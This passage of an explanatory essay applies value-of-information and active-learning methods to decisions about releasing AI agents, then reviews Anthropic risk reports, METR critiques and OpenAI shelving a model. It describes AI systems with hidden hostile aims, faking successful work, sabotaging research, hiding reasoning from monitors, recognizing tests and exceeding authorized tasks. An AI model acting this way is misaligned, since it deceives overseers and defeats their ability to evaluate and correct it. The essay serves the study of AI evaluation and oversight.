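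Without labels, the evaluator has to assume how an agent with each goal would behave in a test, and the conclusion can depend heavily on that assumption. Kovařík and colleagues work through a naive version of this approach before criticizing it. They start with a 50% chance that the coding assistant is misaligned and assume that a misaligned one would write vulnerable code in 1% of tasks. If the assistant then passes all 1,000 tests, the odds that it is misaligned fall below 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant would write vulnerable code in only 1 task in 10,000, it would pass all 1,000 tests about 90% of the time, and the same results should leave the evaluator thinking the assistant is 47.5% likely to be misaligned. A misaligned assistant of this kind would write vulnerable code about once in the example's 10,000 uses after release.

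Her prior is a judgment too, because she has no equivalent of a doctor's clinical records. At a rate of 0.5%, she would need about 2,000 comparable agents whose true goals she knew to observe even ten with a hidden aim, and no developer has those. Reasonable people could put the probability at 0.05% or at 2%. The perfect Test B is worth 1 point at the lower figure and 31 at the higher. At 2%, limited release is already the better choice before any test, so Test B is valuable mostly because it can justify releasing the agent more widely. The payoffs are at least as uncertain, since nobody has a record of how much harm a hostile coding agent does to its users.

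The number of decisions also matters. A delivery company that chooses routes every morning can accept some bad ones because it cares about its average over the year. The coding agent gets one release decision, which will score 100, 98, −60 or −2,000, not the expected 74.5. The many uses that follow don't average out the risk, because the agent has the same goal in all of them. An evaluator can still maximize expected payoff, but only if the points already reflect how much worse a disaster is than a disappointing result.

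Some questions about AI systems fit the original picture better. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studies an agent that conducts tens of thousands of job interviews a week. Reviewers scored 2,611 of its interviews between March and August 2026, and the company could use the scores repeatedly to decide what to repair. Support tickets gave it an outside check on whether the agent was improving. In the paper's model, a finding has zero value exactly when the best repair is the same whatever the finding, and the same rule makes Test A worthless. But the paper measures reliability, which shows up in every batch of interviews. Even so, two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, and the evidence went out of date quickly. By a rough estimate, after about five weeks the uncertainty about the agent's reliability had grown as large as the biggest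 change seen from any update.

Finally, estimates of a test's value assume that the decision-maker will make the best use of the result. *Explanations are a Means to an End* distinguishes the improvement that an explanation of a model could bring in theory from the improvement it brings when real people receive it. These can differ greatly. In the AuditBench experiments, tools that produced accurate evidence on their own often failed to help the AI agent doing the auditing.

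An evaluator often reports to someone else, who may follow a fixed rule. Iqbal and Rainforth prove that more information can then make the expected result worse. Suppose the company's policy is to switch to limited release whenever a test finds any unintended goal. Test B is then worth 9 points, slightly less than before, because the policy allows a limited release of a hostile agent. Test A now causes an average loss of 11.4 points, because in the 30% of cases where it finds the quirk, the company gives up 38 points by restricting an agent it could safely have released to everyone. Skipping Test A would avoid this loss, but the evaluator would do better to persuade the company to distinguish between harmless and harmful goals.

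## How can tests settle a decision without identifying the true goal?

So far the evaluator has valued tests of the coding agent one at a time, but she will often run several in a row and choose each one after seeing the earlier results. She can stop before she knows the agent's goal if one option is good enough for every goal that is still possible.

### Decision region determination

Javdani, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making*, turn this stopping point into a mathematical problem, which they call decision region determination. It starts with a list of hypotheses, each with a prior probability, and a set of tests, each with a cost. Every hypothesis implies a definite result for every test, so each result rules out the hypotheses that implied a different one. There is also a list of possible decisions. A decision's region is the set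 of hypotheses for which it would succeed, and regions can overlap because several decisions may be good enough for the same hypothesis. Testing stops when:

surviving hypotheses ⊆ region of some decision

The task is to reach this point at the lowest expected cost:

expected cost = Σₕ P(h) × (cost of the tests run if h is true)

To use this for the coding agent, the evaluator has to specify what "good enough" means. She might accept any option that scores within 10 points of the best one for the agent's actual goal, or within 40.

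| Agent's actual goal | Options within 10 points of the best | Options within 40 points of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | Broad release | Broad or limited release |
| Intended goal plus a harmless quirk | Broad release | Broad or limited release |
| Making work look successful | Limited release | Limited or no release |
| Hidden hostile aim | No release | No release |

Suppose she has the three perfect tests from before, and they all cost the same. Test A detects the quirk, B the hidden aim, and C the goal of looking successful. To identify the goal, she should run A, then C, then B, stopping once she knows the answer, which takes 2.31 tests on average. To find an option within 10 points of the best, she can skip A and run C, then B if she still needs it, which takes 1.91 tests on average. If she accepts a gap of 40 points, she only needs Test B. If the result is positive, she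 should not release the system. If it is negative, limited release is within 40 points of the best option for all three remaining goals.

The wider tolerance can lead the evaluator to choose an option with a lower expected payoff. After a negative result from Test B, broad release has an expected payoff of 85 points and limited release only 57. Choosing limited release guarantees a payoff within 40 points of the best option, but it lowers the expected payoff by 28 points. Decision region determination requires a choice that is acceptable under every surviving hypothesis, however unlikely, so it is more cautious than maximizing the expected payoff.

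Identifying the true hypothesis is the special case in which every hypothesis has its own region. A standard method for that case is generalized binary search, which always picks the test expected to rule out the most probability. When only the decision matters, this method can use far more tests than necessary. Suppose an agent's goal is equally likely to be any of 100, only one of which is harmful, and there is a perfect test for each. Generalized binary search ranks these tests equally, so it needs about 50 on average, even though a single test for the harmful goal would settle the decision.

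### Cutting the edges between goals

Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, had already found a better method for regions that do not overlap. They draw each hypothesis as a point and join two points with a line, called an edge, if the two hypotheses call for different decisions. The weight of an edge is the product of the two probabilities. Ruling out a hypothesis cuts every edge attached to it, and once no edges are left, all the surviving hypotheses call for the same decision. At each step, the method picks the test with the highest score:

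score of a test = expected weight of the edges it cuts / cost of the test

With a tolerance of 10 points, the coding agent's four goals have five edges:

| Edge | Weight |
|---|---|
| Intended goal – looking successful | 0.605 × 0.09 = 0.0545 |
| Quirk – looking successful | 0.30 × 0.09 = 0.0270 |
| Intended goal – hidden aim | 0.605 × 0.005 = 0.0030 |
| Quirk – hidden aim | 0.30 × 0.005 = 0.0015 |
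| Looking successful – hidden aim | 0.09 × 0.005 = 0.0005 |

There is no edge between the intended goal and the quirk, because the evaluator would release the agent broadly in both cases. A negative result on Test C rules out the goal of looking successful and cuts the three edges attached to it. A positive result rules out the other three goals, so no edges remain. On average, Test C cuts 95% of the total weight.

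| Test | Detects | Average share of weight cut | Information | Value for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Harmless quirk | 53% | 0.88 bits | 0 |
| B | Hidden hostile aim | 6% | 0.045 bits | 10 |
| C | Making work look successful | 95% | 0.44 bits | 8.1 |

Edge-cutting therefore starts with Test C and moves to Test B if the result is negative. This order uses the fewest resources. Even Test A cuts about half the weight, because finding the quirk would rule out both harmful goals and let her stop testing.

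Test B has the lowest score, although it is worth the most for the decision. The weights depend only on probabilities, so releasing a hostile agent counts as no worse than any other mistake. This does little harm if the evaluator keeps testing until the decision is settled, since she will then run Test B anyway unless Test C is positive. But if she can run only one test, she should choose by value, which means choosing Test B.

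### When several options are good enough

Edges between pairs are not always enough when regions overlap. Suppose the evaluator knows that an agent will misuse exactly one of its three permissions: access to the internet, email and customer records. The agent needs at least one permission to do its job, so the company can withdraw only two. Withdrawing internet and email access, for example, is good enough if the agent would misuse one of those two.

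Any two of the three hypotheses share an acceptable option, so there are no edges between them. Edge-cutting would stop before the first test, even though no option is acceptable under all three. Javdani and colleagues solve this with hyperedges, which can join more than two hypotheses. Here, one hyperedge joins all three, and ruling out any one hypothesis cuts it.

A perfect test of any one permission now settles the decision. For example, if the agent would misuse internet access, the company withdraws it, and if not, the company withdraws the other two permissions. Finding out which permission the agent would misuse takes 1.67 tests on average if the three are equally likely.

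In general, the method first groups hypotheses that have exactly the same acceptable decisions. It then draws a hyperedge through every combination of *k* groups, repeats allowed, that no single decision covers. Javdani and colleagues prove that if *k* is large enough, all the hyperedges are cut exactly when some decision is good enough for every surviving hypothesis. It is enough to set *k* to one more than the largest number of regions that any hypothesis belongs to. In the worst case, the computing time grows exponentially with *k*.

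### How close these methods come to the fewest tests

Finding the most efficient plan is intractable for large problems, so both methods choose one test at a time. This works well because their scores are adaptive submodular, which is a form of diminishing returns. The expected gain from a test never increases as other results come in, so a test that looks useless now can't become valuable later.

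Golovin and colleagues concluded that edge-cutting uses at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times as many resources as the best plan, where *p* is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. Javdani and colleagues derived the same bound for hyperedges, with *k* in place of 2. Both results relied on a general theorem about adaptive submodularity, and in 2017 other researchers pointed out a flaw in its proof.

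Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022), in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*, proved a weaker version of the theorem, with both bounds multiplied by four. It applies when the score depends only on the results seen so far, as it does here. The original theorem does not hold in general. Harris and Nagarajan (2024), in *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover*, constructed a four-item problem where choosing one step at a time costs 1.15 times as much as the best plan, and a computer search found another where it costs 1.3 times as much. The original theorem implies that the two costs should be equal in both problems. Neither is an edge-cutting problem, so the original bound may still hold for edge-cutting.

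For the coding agent, *p* is 0.005 and the repaired bound is about 46 times the cost of the best plan, which is too loose to help an evaluator with only three tests. The bounds become useful when there are many tests, because they grow only with the logarithm of 1/*p*. Under a standard assumption in computer science, no fast method can guarantee much better than a logarithmic factor.

*Adaptive Submodular Ranking and Routing* (Navidi, Kambadur and Nagarajan, 2016) gives a faster algorithm for overlapping regions, whose running time does not grow exponentially. The algorithm first narrows the hypotheses until no more remain than the largest region contains, then looks for a region that contains all of the remaining ones. Its guarantee depends on the number of hypotheses and how the regions overlap, but not on the probability of the least likely hypothesis, so it would suit an evaluator who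 wants to keep some very unlikely goals on her list.

### Two alarms that are worthless alone

Two tests can each have no value on their own but be valuable together. An evaluator who ignores the edges and picks whichever test has the highest value for the decision can therefore miss such a pair.

Suppose she has only two imperfect tests for the hidden aim. Each sets off an alarm for 90% of agents that have the aim and for 30% of agents that don't, and their errors are independent. One alarm raises the probability of the hidden aim from 0.5% to 1.49%, just under the 1.51% at which limited release becomes the better choice. She would therefore recommend broad release whatever the result of a single test. Each test alone is worth 0, so an evaluator who looks only one test ahead would run neither.

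Two alarms raise the probability to 4.3%, and limited release is then clearly better. Of 10,000 such agents, about 40 with the hidden aim and 896 without it would set off both alarms. Limited release saves 1,800 points for each agent with the aim and costs an average of 27.6 points for each of the others, so the pair is worth:

0.00405 × 1,800 − 0.08955 × 27.6 = 4.8 points

She needs to run the second test only if the first raises an alarm, because otherwise no result from the second would change her recommendation. Suppose each test subtracts 3 points from her score. Running both would subtract 6, which is more than they add. If she runs the second only after an alarm from the first, testing subtracts 3.9 points on average, and she has a net gain of 0.9.

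This calculation holds only if the tests' errors are independent. If the same harmless oddity in the agent's code triggers both tests, the second alarm is weaker evidence than it seems. If the two tests always agree, the pair has no value, because one test alone has none.

Edge-cutting gives the first test a high score. Because the tests can give wrong results, they can't rule out a goal completely. Golovin and colleagues therefore treat each possible set of results as a hypothesis, and group these hypotheses by the decision that would be best given all the results in the set.

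| Results of the two tests | Probability | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| Both raise an alarm | 9.4% | Limited release |
| Only the first raises an alarm | 20.9% | Broad release |
| Only the second raises an alarm | 20.9% | Broad release |
| Neither raises an alarm | 48.8% | Broad release |

Three edges join the first row to the other three rows. If the first test raises no alarm, it rules out two alarms, which cuts all three edges, and the evaluator can stop. If it raises an alarm, it cuts two edges, and she needs the second test to cut the last one. On average, the first test cuts 93% of the weight, and the method arrives at the cheaper plan of running the second test only after an alarm.

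The value of a single test has the same weakness as the decision loss, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. A test that moves a belief from 0.5% to 1.49% scores zero because the belief hasn't crossed the boundary where the decision changes. Edge weights count partial progress, much as the SPO+ loss does in training. Javdani and colleagues similarly describe their hyperedge score as a substitute for the value of information calculated many tests ahead.

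However, edge-cutting assumes that the decision is worth settling. It would recommend the first alarm test even if each test cost 10 points, because it is designed only to find a low-cost way to reach the decision that all the results would support. The evaluator should therefore first check whether the whole plan is worth its cost. If there are few tests, she can also calculate the value of combinations directly. Twenty tests make only 190 pairs, although they make more than a million possible sets.

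### How much it matters in practice

Golovin and colleagues construct an extreme case in which someone must find a secret number among 1,024 possibilities. Ten tests each report one binary digit of the number, but there is a 50% chance that all ten reports are inverted. An eleventh test reveals whether they are. Together these 11 tests always identify the number, but none of them alone reveals anything about it. Other tests each check a single number. A method that picks each test by its immediate value, or by how much information it alone gives about the secret number, will choose these single-number tests and need about 512 of them on average.

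The differences are smaller in less contrived problems. Javdani and colleagues simulated users who each had one of 1,682 films in mind and would accept any film from a suitable category. Each question showed two films and asked which was closer to the user's target. The table gives the average number of questions needed to find a category.

| Method for choosing questions | 8 categories, each film in 2 | 12 categories, each film in 4 |
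|---|---|---|
| Hyperedge cutting | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Edge-cutting, with each film assigned to one category at random | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Generalized binary search | 8.5 | 7.4 |
| Immediate value of each question | 10.3 | 8.8 |

Edge-cutting and binary search stopped under the same condition as hyperedge cutting, so they needed more questions only because they chose worse ones. With 12 categories, hyperedge cutting took 0.026 seconds when each film belonged to one category and up to two minutes when each belonged to four.

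In another experiment, a simulated robot arm had to push a microwave's button without knowing exactly where the microwave was. It could gather information by moving until it touched something, and it could stop once a single push would work for every position the microwave might still be in. Choosing each move by its immediate value did about as well as hyperedge cutting, probably because two or three moves were usually enough. An evaluator with only a few tests may likewise lose little by valuing them one at a time, unless two of them work like the pair of alarms.

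Noise can make it harder to choose good tests. Golovin and colleagues simulated people choosing between gambles and tried to identify which of four economic theories described each person. When the details of each theory were fixed, a fast approximation of edge-cutting identified the right theory most reliably. Picking questions by their immediate value did significantly worse than picking them at random. When the theories' details were also uncertain, choosing the most informative question did slightly better than the approximation. Golovin and colleagues then used the approximation to choose 30 questions for each of 11 real people, and found that a preference for the highest average payoff best described seven of them.

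### Asking only what separates the best policies

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) also applies this idea to reward functions. Its agent doesn't know what reward to pursue and has to ask an expert. Because answers are hard to get, the agent should ask only what it needs to know to choose a good policy, which is a rule for how to act in each situation.

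In the paper's opening example, a robot can take four steps through a grid to collect food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. The grid contains a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. Only two routes could be the best. Both collect the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A robot that tried to learn the whole reward function would ask about all four.

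The method, called IDRL, works in rounds:

1. It draws several reward functions from its current beliefs and finds the best policy for each. These are the candidate policies.
2. It picks the two candidates whose difference in total reward is most uncertain.
3. It asks the question whose answer should give the most information about that difference.
4. It updates its beliefs and starts again.

If *G*(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, steps 2 and 3 are:

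π₁, π₂ = the pair with the highest entropy of G(π) − G(π′)

question = the one with the most information about G(π₁) − G(π₂)

A policy's total reward is the sum of the rewards in each situation, weighted by how often the policy leads there. This has the same form as the cost of a route, *c·w*. Any situation that both policies reach equally often cancels out of the difference between their totals, as the cherry does, so IDRL uses no questions on it.

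Lindner and colleagues tested IDRL on two simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The table shows the regret of the learned policy after 20 questions.

| Method for choosing questions | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about the reward function | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
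| IDRL, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

IDRL found much better policies without necessarily learning a more accurate reward function overall. But the full version took about 40 hours to run, compared with two or three for the simpler methods. In a driving simulator, its advantage over maximizing information was small. On eight standard robot tasks, a version using neural networks learned faster on average but did worse than asking random questions on a few.

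A simulated expert gave all the answers in these experiments. IDRL is also designed to find a good policy in one environment, and Lindner and colleagues warn that its reward model may not work as well in others. The decision-focused route models had the same weakness when researchers swapped the start and the destination.

### A driving test for an agent's values

IDRL helps an agent find out what a person wants, whereas an evaluator has to find out whether an existing agent wants something acceptable. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) compares the evaluator's task to a driving test, in which a few questions should be enough to pass or fail any agent. The paper counts an agent as aligned if, from every starting point, its behaviour earns within ε of the highest total reward possible under the human's reward function. Setting ε to zero gives exact alignment.

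Their exact test makes two assumptions. The agent is rational, meaning that it always takes an action that is best under its own reward function. The agent and the human also describe situations with the same list of features, and each adds up the features with their own weights. If the agent's weights are *w′*, it passes when:

w′ · (Φ(a) − Φ(b)) > 0 for every best action *a* and every worse action *b*, in every situation

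Here Φ(*a*) counts the features that the human would expect to encounter by taking action *a* and acting in the best way afterwards, with later features counting for less. "Best" and "worse" refer to the human's reward function. Each inequality rules out some weights, and the weights that satisfy all the inequalities form a cone, like the cones of cost vectors that lead to the same route. Any rational agent with weights inside the cone will behave in the best way for the human, so the tester doesn't have to find the agent's exact weights. Many of the inequalities are redundant, and dropping them makes the test short.

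The inequalities have to be strict to rule out ties. An agent that assigned zero reward to everything would consider every action equally good, so it might behave perfectly in a test and differently afterward.

In one example, the human gives 50 points for reaching a green square and subtracts 1 for each white square and 50 for each blue square. Two questions are enough to verify any rational agent that uses these features: whether it would rather reach the green square than visit more white ones, and whether it would rather cross white squares than blue ones. An agent whose weights were all a tenth of the human's would pass, and so would many agents with other weights.

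In random grid worlds, tests that used an agent's weights or preferences were always correct. Brown and colleagues then tried a driving simulator in which the tester has to infer the human's reward function from the human's preferences between pairs of trips. With simulated human answers, the best tests classified every agent correctly, and one of them needed only six of the 100 questions originally put to the human. In a small pilot study with real people's preferences, the resulting test was 72% accurate.

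Brown and colleagues also prove that two questions can establish approximate alignment across an infinite family of environments that share the same situations and reward function. However, the tester must be able to build any environment and see everything the agent would do in it. Learning the reward function itself would take more questions as the number of situations and the required precision increase.

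### When the agent is irrational or its reward is hidden

For present-day AI systems, an evaluator can't look up the weights. If she can only observe actions, exact verification is impossible, because an agent that gives the right answer once may act differently the next time it faces the same situation. Brown and colleagues tried three shortcuts for choosing which situations to test. The first tested every situation where the choice of action matters a lot, which led to many redundant questions. The second used the situations behind the essential inequalities, which made the test shorter, but it passed more misaligned agents than the third. The third used situations along trips chosen to reveal as much as possible about the reward function. It was nearly always correct but needed more questions than the second.

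A short test is far less informative if the agent isn't rational, because the tester relies on rationality to infer everything the agent will do from a few answers. The language model that kept picking up a useless key in Arghal and colleagues' grid might well have said it preferred the goal square, and still have gone for the key. Brown and colleagues allow for small imperfections by keeping only questions where the two choices differ by at least ε under the human's reward function. This makes a nearly aligned agent less likely to fail the test, but it doesn't help predict an agent whose actions don't follow from its preferences.

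IDRL has a similar problem if an evaluator uses it to study an AI system's goals. The method needs someone who can answer questions about the reward, even if the answers are noisy, and nobody can answer such questions about a language model's goals.

*The Alignment Auditor* (2025), which infers a distribution over reward functions from a language model's outputs, suggests a less demanding approach. An evaluator could draw many reward functions from such a distribution and calculate the share that falls inside the acceptable cone. This would give her a probability instead of a pass or a fail, and she could use it to calculate expected payoffs. She could then choose further tests for what they reveal about the cone's border, and ignore differences between reward functions well inside it.

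The shared list of features would still be a weak point. Brown and colleagues note that the features can be complex, that a neural network can learn them, and that robots can sometimes detect when they need a new one. But if a coding agent also cares about how much computing power it controls, and no question involves computing power, its answers could match the human's every time.

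## Do developers and evaluators already test this way?

Brown and colleagues' driving test can pass or fail an agent without determining exactly what the agent values. Some AI companies now publish assessments with a similar aim. Since 2025, Anthropic has issued reports on the risk that its models will act against the company's intentions and help bring about a catastrophe. In these reports, Anthropic assesses whether a model has dangerous goals rather than trying to identify what its goals are.

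### Looking only for dangerous goals

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covers all the company's models, including those that only its staff use, but concentrates on Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. One of the risks is sabotage, by which Anthropic means a model tampering with an organization's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model that helps with safety research could alter the results.

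Anthropic looked for what it calls dangerous coherent misaligned goals, where "coherent" means that a goal motivates the model consistently across many kinds of ordinary use. Most of what an evaluator could learn about a model's goals would not help determine whether it has a goal of this kind. For the coding agent, the intended goal and the harmless quirk would both count as safe, so an evaluator would not need Test A.

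An agent whose goal is to make its work look successful might fake results for years without coming near a catastrophe, so it could pass an assessment of sabotage risk. But in the evaluator's payoff table, that goal was reason enough to choose limited release. A company choosing between broad and limited release therefore has to test for more than catastrophe. Anthropic covers some other behaviour in its system cards, the documents it publishes with each new model.

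The nonprofit METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, restates Anthropic's argument as four claims in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026):

1. Anthropic's training methods are relatively unlikely to produce dangerous coherent goals.
2. Its tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests.
4. Opus 4.6 is too limited in its secret reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm easily under Anthropic's monitoring and security.

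If the fourth claim is true, an attempt at sabotage would probably fail whatever the model's goals are, so the first three claims matter much less. The same reasoning applies to stopping the tests once one option is good enough for every goal that is still possible.

Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". It separately considered the risk that its own models add and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The first is the relevant one for Anthropic's own releases, and the second would matter more to a government writing rules for the whole industry. The company also concluded that its development and deployment of AI passed a cost-benefit test for society, because this work keeps it in a position to do beneficial things. That judgement concerns a far broader decision than whether to release a particular model to everyone or to a few customers.

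### How a limited release narrowed the tests

In April, Anthropic assessed a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. The company's staff used it heavily, but only a small set of outside customers had access, so Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) leaves out the risks from outside use. The February report covers eight pathways to a catastrophe, including sabotage inside other AI companies and governments, while the April update covers only the six that could begin at Anthropic itself.

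The evaluator of the coding agent used tests to choose a kind of release. In this case, the kind of release also determined what Anthropic had to assess. That saved effort, but Anthropic would have to cover the missing pathways before using the same assessment to justify a broad release.

A model can do harm only if it attempts something harmful and succeeds. Anthropic assessed these separately, using its alignment tests to judge whether the model would attempt harm and its monitoring and security to judge whether an attempt would succeed. Mythos Preview appeared to be the best-aligned model Anthropic had released, yet Anthropic rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The new model was more capable and worked more independently, so a bad goal could have done more damage. Likewise, if the probability of the coding agent's hidden aim fell by half, to 0.25%,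 and the harm from broad release tripled to 6,000 points, the expected harm would rise from 10 points to 15.

Anthropic based its prior on several kinds of evidence. Earlier models had shown no warning signs of dangerous coherent goals after release. The company gave this less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a larger jump in ability than earlier releases had been. It also acknowledged that a model trying to avoid detection might do nothing noticeable for many months. Researchers had also deliberately trained misaligned models and found that small changes to the normal training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment, but those experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which were much weaker than Mythos Preview.

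One part of this work was clearly aimed at dangerous goals. Anthropic scanned its training tasks for any that rewarded pursuing goals that reach far into the real world, beyond the task, or in which gaining power, resources or influence would help a model score well. No task scored highly on these criteria, and staff found nothing concerning when they read the highest-scoring ones. For Opus 4.6, METR learned that a similar scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, although a basic human check of those tasks reduced its concern. A more general check for flawed training tasks caught many problems before the training of Mythos Preview, but not all.

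### The three terms in the August report

By August, Anthropic was assessing Claude Mythos 5 and a stronger internal model it calls Model 2. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) defines misalignment as a property of a single computation inside a model, and no longer centres on coherent goals. Roughly, a computation is misaligned if it could affect what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it clearly objectionable. Under this definition, a coherent bad goal is one of several sources of misalignment.

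The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through the definitions. Misalignment is known if Anthropic has reason to think it probably exists. It is pervasive if it occurs across a broad range of situations, so that training or testing should reveal it, and context-dependent if it needs conditions narrow enough for the tests to miss. It is severe if it could contribute to one of the listed pathways. Anthropic uses these categories to split the risk it covers into three terms:

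covered risk = risk from known misalignment + risk from unknown severe pervasive misalignment + risk from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment

Each term is then a product:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic attaches words to these quantities, not numbers:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability and harm | Would safeguards prevent catastrophic harm? |
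|---|---|---|
| Known | Low expected harm | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low expected harm | Likely |

The product resembles the value of a perfect test. For the coding agent's hidden aim, both are 10 points with no extra safeguards. If the company installed monitoring that prevented 90% of the harm from a broad release, the expected harm and the value of Test B would both fall to 1 point. An evaluator might then reasonably ask for better monitoring instead of another test of the agent's goals.

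However, one false assumption can make more than one factor wrong. Anthropic's first claim in the August report is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the company's oversight without leaving evidence. If that claim is false, a lack of warning signs is weaker evidence that a model has no dangerous goal, and monitoring is less likely to stop an attempt to act on one. Mowshowitz makes this objection to the second row of the table, arguing that if pervasive misalignment exists and Anthropic still doesn't know about it, the safeguards have probably missed it too.

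In the coding example, suppose the evaluator learns that the agent is good at hiding its reasoning. She raises her estimate of the probability of the hidden aim from 0.5% to 1%, and her estimate of the share of harm that monitoring would miss from 10% to 50%. The expected harm rises from 1 point to 10, although neither change alone would have raised it above 5.

Tests of covert capabilities are therefore a good use of effort, because one result can change several terms. Anthropic looked at how well its models reason without writing the reasoning down, leave things out of what they write, disguise their actions and choose when to misbehave. It found them weak at these skills. An evaluator can run such tests without a theory of the model's goals, although a model that was very good at hiding might also hide that skill. Anthropic lists as one limitation of its assessment that the models' covert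 capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

### From "very low" to "low"

The August report also raised the risk rating. The name and exact scope of the risk have changed since February, but the ratings are roughly comparable:

| Month in 2026 | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
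| June | Claude Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

The June rating comes from the Mythos 5 system card, in which Anthropic (2026) corrected a summary that had mistakenly said "low". Within two months, the company had raised its rating for an assessment that included the same model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's argument still implied that the covered risk was very low, but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. Mowshowitz agrees with the higher rating and points out that Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, so the total could hardly have been lower.

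It is harder to tell what the new rating changed. Axios reported that Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2 but was not slowing its AI development broadly. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic might be keeping the model internal because it is too specialized or too dangerous for the public, or because releasing it could speed up other developers. An outsider can't tell from this whether a rating of "very low" would have led to a different choice. The coding agent's evaluator, by contrast, could say in advance that she would switch to limited release if the probability of the hidden aim rose above 1.5%.

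### What METR accepted and disputed

METR has usually agreed with Anthropic's conclusions about sabotage while disputing some of the reasoning. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. But it thought Opus 4 could be doing a good deal of simple misaligned reasoning without writing it down, and that Anthropic's tests might not reveal it.

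METR grades its objections by how much they affect the decision, or at least the conclusion. An issue is "critical" if it is severe enough to make METR disagree with the main conclusion, "significant" if it adds real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't change the conclusion, and "minor" if it is very unlikely to matter. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR raised several significant issues and no critical ones.

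That review accepted the rating of "very low but not negligible". METR agreed with the first, second and fourth claims but was uncertain about the third, that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals from the tests. Outside the alignment assessment, people had seen the model misbehave in mild ways that the assessment had not caught, so METR thought that other bad behaviour might also have gone unnoticed. It also suspected that the model could recognize artificial tests. Such recognition seems to have become more common since. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts in an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 scored high for it.

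METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do. The main evidence was a small survey of employees, and the report contained few predictions that the model's success or failure at a task could disprove. This matters for the fourth claim, which, if true, would settle the question regardless of the model's goals.

METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer can sensibly use this evidence, but it comes too late for whoever decides on the release. A company can get some of this evidence earlier by releasing a model in stages.

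The most relevant objection here, though a less prominent one, is METR's point that Anthropic never said, even roughly, how often or in what way a model would have to misbehave for the behaviour to count as evidence of dangerous coherent goals. In 2025, METR had already asked Anthropic to say which evidence was critical, meaning that a different result would have changed the conclusion.

An evaluator can work this out for the coding agent. The hidden aim has a probability of 0.5%, and her recommendation changes at about 1.5%. So she should change it after any finding that is at least about three times as likely from an agent with the hidden aim as from one without it. A planned test can't affect the release if it can't produce evidence that strong, even combined with other findings. Without such a threshold, evaluators can record one mild misbehaviour after another and conclude each time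 that it isn't enough evidence of a dangerous goal.

Anthropic's April update on Mythos Preview includes a section on observations that could change its risk assessment. Listing them comes close to stating a margin, if they are specific enough to check whether they have happened.

METR was more critical of Anthropic's work on another risk, that AI will automate research and speed it up dangerously. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey, and METR thought the results provided little evidence because of the small sample, the survey's wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

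The terms of these reviews have been changing. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could veto publication. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. With that access, reviewers can ask for the tests most likely to change their minds, rather than only criticize tests the company has already chosen.

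### A release that OpenAI stopped

The link between tests and a decision is easier to see at OpenAI. In September 2026, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Safety chief Saachi Jain said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

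Given those behaviours, the model might have been trying to look successful or to finish its tasks by any means, or it might have had no stable goal at all. OpenAI could hold it back without finding out which. But an outsider who knows only the general kinds of failure can't tell how far the model fell short of the standard, or which further test might have reversed the decision. That would require the individual tests, the scores and the pass marks.

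In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes stricter rules that it says are slowing its releases. It now uses safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

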